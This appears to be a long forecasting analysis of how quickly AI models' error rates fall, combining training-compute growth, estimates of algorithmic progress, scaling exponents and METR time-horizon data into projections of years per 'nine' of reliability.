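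Longer runs add a lot to the growth of training compute under either figure. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6x a year under the first figure and 2.9x under the second. Very long runs are poor value because a developer who started later would have better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being economical beyond about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

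Precision is the number of bits that a chip uses to store each number. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit doubles the operations in a run without adding chips. Epoch AI found that past changes of number format took three to four years to spread widely. A doubling over that period is worth about 1.2x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4x for longer runs and 3x for more chips gives almost exactly 5x, even if the share of chips stays constant. This is a rough reconstruction, and it counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, although a less precise operation may contribute slightly less to training.

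Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because the delay between a chip's sale and its use is unknown. Manufacturers had recorded sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers with the most compute, these three plus Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, probably had less than half of the compute in operation. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million, though the estimate for DeepMind alone ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million.

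Developers still have room to grow, but one that grows faster than the industry uses it up quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of world compute and grow 4x a year while the world grows 3x. The table extends the example until they run out of chips, with the world stock starting at 100.

| Year | World stock | Two developers | Share | Their growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
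| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 4x |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 4x |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 4x |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 4x |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 4x |
| 6 | 72,900 | 72,900 | 100% | 3.6x |
| 7 | 218,700 | 218,700 | 100% | 3x |

For five years, the developers' own growth shows no sign of a limit. In year 6 a fourfold increase would take 112% of the world's chips, and from year 7 they can grow only as fast as the chip stock. In practice they would hit the limit sooner, since other companies want chips too and have reserved many of them under long contracts. A forecaster who extends a developer's recent growth therefore also needs to know what share of the world's chips the developer already has.

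### Experiments and customers

A developer can also enlarge its training runs by moving chips from other work, which uses most of its chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D) in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for running models, based on press reports of the company's own projections.

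The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small share of R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute costs. They estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs by converting each released model's training compute into chip-hours, priced at $1.50 to $3 each. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

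These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model and would be about 12% without it.

The split allows a rough check on the 5x trend. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion. If half went to R&D, R&D compute spending rose 1.6x, from $5 billion the year before to $8 billion. Allowing for better chips, computing power rose about 2.4x. For final runs to have grown 5x over the same year, their share of R&D compute would have had to double, from about 10% to 20%. Two more years of doubling would take that share to 80% and leave little for experiments. The two spending figures come from different sources and may not cover the same things, so this comparison can't show that OpenAI's runs fell behind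 the trend.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly concludes that developers whose total compute grows more slowly could still increase training compute 5x a year by giving training a larger fraction of it, but only for another one to two years.

### Whether reinforcement learning counts

Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, a phase after pretraining in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. The usual definition of training compute includes this phase because it helps produce the final version of the model. Denain and Wu count it as part of final runs.

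Reinforcement learning compute is harder to estimate. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens works for pretraining because outsiders can often find or guess how much text a developer used. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training material, and hardly anyone outside the developer knows how many attempts it made. The hardware method is also harder to apply, because chips spend much of this phase generating text, which uses less of their capacity. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's maximum speed. For reinforcement learning they give 5 to 20% in one place and 1 to 10% in another, so the same number of chip-hours could mean very different numbers of operations.

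Counting reinforcement learning compute can change the growth rate for a few years. Suppose that reinforcement learning makes up 5% of a run and grows tenfold a year, while pretraining grows threefold. Total training compute then grows 3.4x in the first year, 4.0x in the second and 5.6x in the third, by which time reinforcement learning is two thirds of the run. After that, its growth has to slow to match growth in the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could not keep scaling reinforcement learning at the current rate for more than one or two years. That period is nearly over, so any boost to total compute growth from reinforcement learning may be ending.

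Counting reinforcement learning also means applying the exponent α = 0.25 to a kind of training it wasn't measured on. The benchmark experiments behind it covered only pretraining, and an operation used to practise tasks could reduce errors by more or by less than one used to train on general text. Including reinforcement learning is still better for a forecast, because leaving it out would understate how much compute developers now use to make models reliable at particular tasks.

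### Growth factors of 5x, 3x and 2x

Three growth factors cover the plausible range. Fivefold growth is the measured trend in the quantity the formula uses, and it is the natural assumption if developers can keep lengthening their training runs and increasing their share of chips.

Without those temporary sources, growth would be roughly threefold. That matches the growth of the world's chip stock in 2025, is close to the record for a single data centre, and is at the low end of the 2.9x to 3.6x that would remain if training runs stopped getting longer. Threefold growth is hard to rule out as a guess about the closed models of 2026.

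Twofold annual growth is slower than every rate in the first table, so it would be a slowdown not yet seen in the data. Compute would grow at this rate if training budgets rose by about a third each year and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year.

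## Algorithmic progress and the projection if trends hold

Projecting reliability from training compute alone underestimates how fast it improves, because developers also improve their model designs, training procedures and data every year. A new model therefore makes fewer mistakes than an older one trained with the same compute. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. At 3x a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

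### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is worth 3 × 10²⁶ of last year's FLOP. Effective compute takes the place of training compute in the power law:

error rate = A × (M × C)^(−α)

where M is the accumulated gain. If C grows by a factor g each year and M by a factor m, then

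nines per year = α × log₁₀(g × m) = α × log₁₀(g) + α × log₁₀(m)

Algorithmic progress adds to the nines gained from compute. With α = 0.25, compute growth of 5x a year gives 0.17 nines a year, and algorithmic progress of 3x a year adds another 0.12. Without algorithmic progress, each nine would take 5.7 years instead of 3.4.

### Two ways to measure algorithmic progress

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early example, in which Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, which meant that efficiency doubled every 16 months. The estimate depends on the score chosen. Algorithms appear to matter less if the score is easy, because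 early models could reach it with a little more compute, and they appear to explain nearly everything if the score is hard, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it.

The other way is to compare models trained with similar compute at different dates and record how much the score has risen. This rise is the improvement that comes without extra compute, which is what a forecast of nines requires. But expressing it as a multiple of compute requires knowing how much extra compute would have produced the same rise.

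Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured algorithmic progress both ways. They used results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to score every model's capability on a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The compute needed for a fixed capability fell by between 2x and 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. At fixed compute, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. By their average conversion between compute and capability, a rise of 0.4 units is equivalent to about 11x more compute, so the two medians agree well. The individual estimates are very noisy because each is based on only a few models.

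They trust a third calculation more, which fits

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods, which isolates the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Gaining 0.297 units from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute, so the central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6x a year. The uncertainty range is 1x to 50x, mostly because k differed so much between the three generations.

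### Estimates from 2x to 10x a year

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective each year. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5.3x to 1.8x a year.

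That interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by one of the 2024 study's authors, gives 1.5x to 64x after an update to the data. The fit also relied on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. That assumption is clearly false and could bias the result in either direction.

Other figures near 3x offer only limited support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of 3x derived from falling prices. But those are prices for running models, and their fall doesn't imply that training got cheaper. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives 3.5x a year from the growth of time horizons.

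Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a lower estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and extrapolated the compute savings to larger scales. They could account for efficiency gains of 2.1x a year between 2012 and 2023.

At the other end, Epoch AI's opinion piece gives a guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, when training after pretraining is included. The table shows what each central estimate would mean for reliability if training compute grows 5x a year and α is 0.25.

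| Source | Algorithmic progress per year | Nines per year | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5x | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI's opinion piece | 10x | 0.42 | 2.4 |

These disagreements affect the projection less than proportionally because it depends on the logarithm of algorithmic progress. An estimate of 10x is almost five times as high as one of 2.1x, but it raises the projected nines per year by only two thirds.

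Recent data fit the upper half of the table better. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. If training compute grew 5x a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, algorithmic progress after that date would have been about 12x a year. Much of this progress probably came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models use more computation on each answer, and developers can switch from conventional to reasoning models only once.

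### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest published estimates use a different measure, the yearly fall in the lowest compute used so far to reach a given benchmark score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, calculates this fall for a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, using models released between 2023 and 2025. Across the scores, the median fall is 16x a year and a weighted average is about 60x. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

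This is catch-up progress, the rate at which developers reduce the compute needed to repeat what someone has already achieved. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the best performance available. A forecast of nines estimates when a model will first reach a given error rate, so it requires the frontier rate, which can be much slower.

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's opinion piece cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the BERT language model and took about 3% of the compute to train. This saving depends on someone having already trained the larger model, and distillation doesn't let a developer with the largest budget go beyond the best existing model. Followers also know that the target is achievable and may know roughly how the leader reached it.

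The method can also overstate progress when the first model to reach a score used far more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. That difference doesn't reflect a week of algorithmic progress. Without Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average is still 44x, down from 57x, and the median stays at 16x.

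Comparing two models from the same company gives a similar rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency improved roughly 40x a year. But the newer model was a reasoning model that used many more tokens per answer, and the compute for those extra tokens offset some of the saving in training.

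Once the first model with two nines appears, catch-up rates can help estimate how soon many developers could afford to train one. Putting 60x into the formula with α = 0.25 would give 0.62 nines a year, more than twice the pace at 3x, but it would count copying as discovery. Frontier progress isn't necessarily slow, though. If extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods could matter most there.

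### Whether a better algorithm works like more compute

The formula treats a threefold algorithmic gain the same as a threefold increase in compute. This assumes that a better algorithm shifts the line on a log-log graph of error rate against compute to the left without changing its slope. The evidence for this assumption is reasonable over short periods and weaker over long ones.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tested the idea on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which two companies trained with different methods. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both. After allowing for the families' different levels, a shared slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, although the line flattened slightly at the top. Since both families date from 2024, this is weak evidence about whether the slope changes as methods improve over a decade.

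The slopes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* vary more. The return to compute, k, was 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also lacked the data to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. In the 2024 study, scaling laws with changing exponents fitted almost as well as the one with fixed exponents, so historical data don't show whether gains depend on scale either.

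Gundlach and colleagues tested whether algorithmic improvements act like extra compute. They replaced four components of a modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with older versions. The slope of loss against compute hardly changed, so those improvements acted like extra compute. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, did change the slope. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was equivalent to 352 times as much compute, although the experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of that scale.

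When a new method changes the slope of the error curve, its advantage grows with compute, which makes an old invention look like continuing progress. Suppose a new method raises the error exponent from 0.20 to 0.25 and has the same error rate as the old method at some level of compute. At 10,000 times that level, the old method would need 10 times more compute to match the new one. At 100 million times that level, it would need 100 times more, so the measured algorithmic gain has grown tenfold without any further invention.

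This can lead a forecaster to count the same gain twice. Krajewski and colleagues measured their error exponents on modern Transformers, so α already includes the benefit of the Transformer's steeper slope. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about 10x of the gains up to 2023 to changes other than the switch from LSTMs. About 3.7x of this came from a better balance between model size and amount of data, and the rest from changes that help equally at every scale. Even if the whole 10x came between 2017 and 2023, that is 1.5x a year. If compute also grows 5x a year and α is 0.25, each nine would take 4.6 years.

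That is probably too pessimistic, because the reconstruction leaves out better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the gains from changing the model, from GPT-2 to the recent open model OLMo-2, with the gains from changing the data. The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while newer collections draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to select the most useful text. Data accounted for most of the gain, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered little.

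A single multiplier also describes the effect of better data poorly, because the gains vary by task. Adding worked programming problems to the training data reduces programming errors much more than map-reading errors. Ho, Denain and colleagues found signs of this when they compared actual scores with those predicted from overall capability. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about identifying locations from images, while Google's did the reverse. A 6x average gain could therefore be 20x on one task and 2x on another, adding a different number of nines to each.

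Developers may also train for the benchmarks, which would raise scores more than reliability in use. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, less than three months of progress at the average frontier rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test covered 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

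New training methods could change the exponent again. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge explains that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed on some attempts. It would have done little for a much weaker model, so its value depends on scale. Reinforcement learning also reduces task errors without improving the prediction of ordinary text, so the 2024 estimate of 3x would include none of this gain.

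Treating algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute is acceptable for a few years if compute grows steadily. It is less safe if compute growth slows, because the algorithmic gains that depend on scale would slow too.

### The central projection

The central case takes 5x a year for training compute and 3x for algorithms. The 3x rate is cautious given progress since 2024, but it leaves some allowance for counting gains twice. With the middle exponent, the calculation is:

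- effective growth: 5 × 3 = 15x a year
- orders of magnitude: log₁₀(15) = 1.18 a year
- nines: 0.25 × 1.18 = 0.29 a year
- time per nine: 1 ÷ 0.29 = 3.4 years

At 6x algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 30x a year, or 1.48 orders of magnitude. The table gives nines per year for all three exponents, with years per nine in brackets.

| Algorithmic progress | Effective growth | α = 0.12 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.45 |
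|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5x | 0.08 (12) | 0.17 (5.7) | 0.31 (3.2) |
| 3x a year | 15x | 0.14 (7.1) | 0.29 (3.4) | 0.53 (1.9) |
| 6x a year | 30x | 0.18 (5.6) | 0.37 (2.7) | 0.66 (1.5) |

Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 6x per year increases the number of nines gained per year by 26%. Algorithmic progress accounts for 41% of the nines gained at 3x and slightly more than half at 6x, with compute growth accounting for the rest.

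In the last column, the exponent of 0.45 already includes the algorithmic progress that accompanied compute, so multiplying it by the growth of effective compute counts that progress twice. Spreading the same improvement over 1.18 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70 reduces the exponent to 0.27, close to the middle value, and the pace to 0.31 nines a year. A pace of 0.53 nines a year would require errors to fall with effective compute at an exponent of 0.45, which none of the benchmark fits showed.

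### Which input contributes most to the spread

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at α = 0.25, compute growth of 5x and algorithmic progress of 3x.

| Input | Range | Nines per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error exponent | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.53 | 3.8 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1x to 50x | 0.17 to 0.60 | 3.4 |
| Compute growth | 2x to 5x | 0.19 to 0.29 | 1.5 |

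The exponent affects the projection most. Algorithmic progress has nearly as much effect only over the full range from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Over the narrower range in Epoch AI's opinion piece, 2x to 50x, the highest projection is 2.4 times the lowest.

Combining the extremes of all three inputs gives a range of 0.04 to 1.08 nines a year, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because the inputs aren't independent. Researchers observe how fast models improve and then divide the improvement between compute and algorithms, so the less they attribute to compute, the more they must attribute to algorithms. The table illustrates this for the three Llama families, using k and the yearly rise in b from Ho, Denain and colleagues and assuming that compute grows 5x a year.

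| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Total | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20x |

The implied rate of algorithmic progress varies fivefold, but the total rate of improvement hardly changes. A high rate of algorithmic progress therefore goes with a low return to compute, and combining 20x or 50x with α = 0.45 would imply much faster improvement than anyone has observed. The split between compute and algorithms makes little difference to the forecast while both trends continue, but it becomes important when one of them slows.

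The same data give a rough estimate of nines per year that doesn't depend on the division. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as capability rises. To fix the scale, they set the slope to 1 for Winogrande, the pronoun test, so near the top of its curve each extra unit of capability divides the error rate by e, about 2.72. Frontier capability has risen by an average of 0.55 units a year, which works out at 0.24 nines a year on that test. This is a little below the central estimate of 0.29, but other benchmarks have different slopes, and the curve doesn't account for questions that a model gets right by guessing.

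### From one nine to four

Going from 90% to 99.99% success takes three more nines. The table shows how much effective compute must grow to achieve this and how long that would take if compute keeps growing 5x a year.

| Error exponent | Increase in effective compute | Years at 3x algorithmic progress | Years at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 10²⁵ times | 21 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 10¹² times | 10 | 8.1 |
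| 0.45 | about 5 million times | 5.7 | 4.5 |

A system that fails at one task in ten in late 2026 would, in the central case, fail at one in a hundred by early 2030 and one in ten thousand around the start of 2037. It would reach that fourth nine in 2048 with the low exponent and in 2032 with the high one. These dates apply to one kind of task of fixed difficulty. Users who give the system harder work as it improves will see its failure rate fall more slowly, or not at all.

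In the central case, physical training compute would have to grow about 14 million-fold over those ten years, and algorithms would have to become about 74,000 times as efficient. Reaching the second nine would take about three and a half years of growth at present rates, while reaching the fourth would require both trends to last well into the 2030s.

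## Checking the projection against measured progress

The central projection of 0.29 nines a year is based on exponents that researchers measured on small models. The obvious check for frontier models is the series of time horizons from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a fixed success rate. Comparing horizons with nines, which measure the success rate at a fixed task length, requires an assumption about how failure depends on length.

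### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long the agent spends on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

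The table uses rounded horizons from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except in the last row. That row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, counted here as 40 hours.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
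|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 4.0 months |

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March, and later estimates are closer to four months. The newest is from November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results and added much longer tasks. Faisal gives the doubling time from that update as about 3.6 months.

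### Half-lives and nines

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple link between task length and failure in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the human's working time. Its success rate then halves with each further horizon length, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of T,

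success rate = 2^(−t/T)

When the task is much shorter than the horizon, this gives

error rate ≈ 0.693 × t/T

The error rate on a fixed short task is therefore inversely proportional to the horizon. An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes fails at 0.69% of one-minute tasks, and one with a horizon of 1,000 minutes fails at 0.069%. Gaining a nine requires a tenfold longer horizon, or log₂(10) = 3.32 doublings. This takes 23 months if horizons double every seven months, and 13 months if they double every four.

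Ord explains the constant failure rate by supposing that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which have to succeed. An agent that often noticed and repaired its own mistakes would do better on long tasks than this model predicts. About half of the human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the figures may mix strong testers with weak ones, which would also make the success rate fall more slowly than the model predicts.

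For AI agents, Ord's curve fitted the original data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord's curve implies that the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise.

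### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, fits a constant failure rate much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original suite, the model's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon is 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, less than a third of what a constant failure rate implies.

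METR's logistic curve can accommodate this because its steepness is adjustable. In terms of the odds of failure (failures divided by successes), the curve is

error rate / success rate = (t/T)^s

where s is the slope. At 80% success the odds of failure are 1 to 4, so

s = ln(4) / ln(T₅₀/T₈₀) = ln(4) / ln(289/27) = 0.585

On a short task the success rate is close to 1, so the error rate is roughly (t/T)^0.585. Cutting errors tenfold therefore requires a horizon about 51 times as long (10^(1/0.585)). That is 5.7 doublings, which take 40 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 23 months if it doubles every four.

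Both conversions extrapolate the curves beyond 80%, the highest success rate METR reports. The table shows how much their results differ for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, logistic curve with s = 0.585 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min (measured) |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |
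| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

A task that takes a person a tenth of a second is meaningless, so the logistic curve can't be right for very short tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would be hard to measure. An agent with two nines of reliability would fail about once on a suite of a hundred short tasks, and one broken task would double its apparent failure rate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively, in the original data.

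Comparing individual models is less reassuring. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the 50% horizon grew 4.9x but the 80% horizon only 1.8x. On a 15-minute task, the failure rate fell from 20% to about 15%, a pace of 0.16 nines a year. The logistic slope fell from 1.01 to 0.585, and extending both curves to one-minute tasks suggests the newer model would fail more than twice as often as the older one (3.5% against 1.6%). This is implausible. It is more likely that successes on a few long tasks flattened the whole curve, because a single curve has to fit tasks of all lengths.

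Tasks of the same length also vary widely in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A steady risk of failure per minute would produce more uniform results. An agent with a 50% success rate on the suite could therefore succeed nearly every time for a user whose work resembles the first group of tasks, and almost never for one whose work resembles the second.

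A wide gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons delays reliable use. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by a few months at the recent pace and about a year at the long-run pace. With the ratio between the two horizons measured for Claude Opus 4.5, the delay would be 3.4 doublings, or 14 months at the recent pace and 24 months at the long-run pace.

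### Comparing horizons with the projection

The next table gives the pace that each doubling time implies, with months per nine in brackets.

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Nines per year, constant failure rate | Nines per year, logistic with s = 0.585 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 0.52 (23) | 0.30 (40) |
| 4 months (later readings) | 0.90 (13) | 0.53 (23) |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.00 (12) | 0.59 (20) |
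| 89 days (January 2026 table) | 1.24 (10) | 0.72 (17) |

With the long-run doubling time and the logistic slope, the pace is 0.30 nines a year, almost the same as the central projection of 0.29. Every other combination of doubling time and slope gives a faster pace, by up to a factor of four. The projection is therefore the right order of magnitude for the years up to 2025, but probably too slow from 2024 onwards if errors on fixed tasks fell as fast as horizons grew.

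The horizons also give another estimate of the error exponent α. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* used two families of open models to estimate that the horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as long. If errors on a fixed task fall as the horizon to the power s, then α = 0.454 × s. This gives 0.27 with the logistic slope, and 0.45 with a constant failure rate, for which s is 1. The lower figure is close to the middle value of 0.25 and within the range of the twelve benchmarks, while the higher one is above all twelve.

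This multiplication combines an elasticity from open models of 2024 with a slope from a much stronger model of late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 has a shallower slope than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If stronger models tend to have shallower slopes, neither 0.27 nor 0.45 will stay constant as compute grows.

An exponent of about 0.45 can either exclude or include algorithmic progress. The elasticity of 0.454 comes from comparing models that a developer trained with the same methods, so it isolates the effect of compute, assuming a constant failure rate. Effective compute, which adds algorithmic progress, grows 15x a year, and this gives 0.53 nines a year. Attributing all the growth in time horizons to training compute gives a similar exponent, but one that already includes better algorithms. A seven-month doubling time and 5x annual compute growth imply an elasticity of 0.74, which the logistic slope converts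 to α = 0.43.

The close match between 0.53 nines a year and the 0.52 in the table is not independent evidence, because *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year from the same growth in horizons.

### Why horizons sped up after 2024

Training compute grew about 5x a year both before and after 2024, yet the doubling time of horizons fell from about seven months to about four. At an elasticity of 0.454, doubling every four months, or 8x a year, would require effective compute to grow about 100x a year. If training compute supplied 5x of that, algorithms would have to supply about 20x, compared with 2.7x at the old pace. If algorithms still supplied only 2.7x, training compute would have to grow about 36x a year, which would be very hard to miss.

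Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the recent speedup in horizon growth, because it started from a small share of compute and developers could increase it very quickly for a while. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, estimates that horizons have recently grown about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 still corresponds to 10x a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

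Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and METR's main suite consists of such tasks. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, tasks without a clear answer should have improved less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks without a clear answer in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results fit the explanation, but they show only that models are weaker at judgement and don't establish that their judgement has improved more slowly. In earlier work on other domains, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels.

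More computation per answer probably contributed too. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in December 2024, just before the doubling times in the first table shorten. METR gives agents a token budget for each run and checks that it was large enough, so its measurements include gains from long reasoning. The projection counts only training compute, so these gains show up as algorithmic progress. Unlike a better training method, long reasoning costs the customer extra money on every task.

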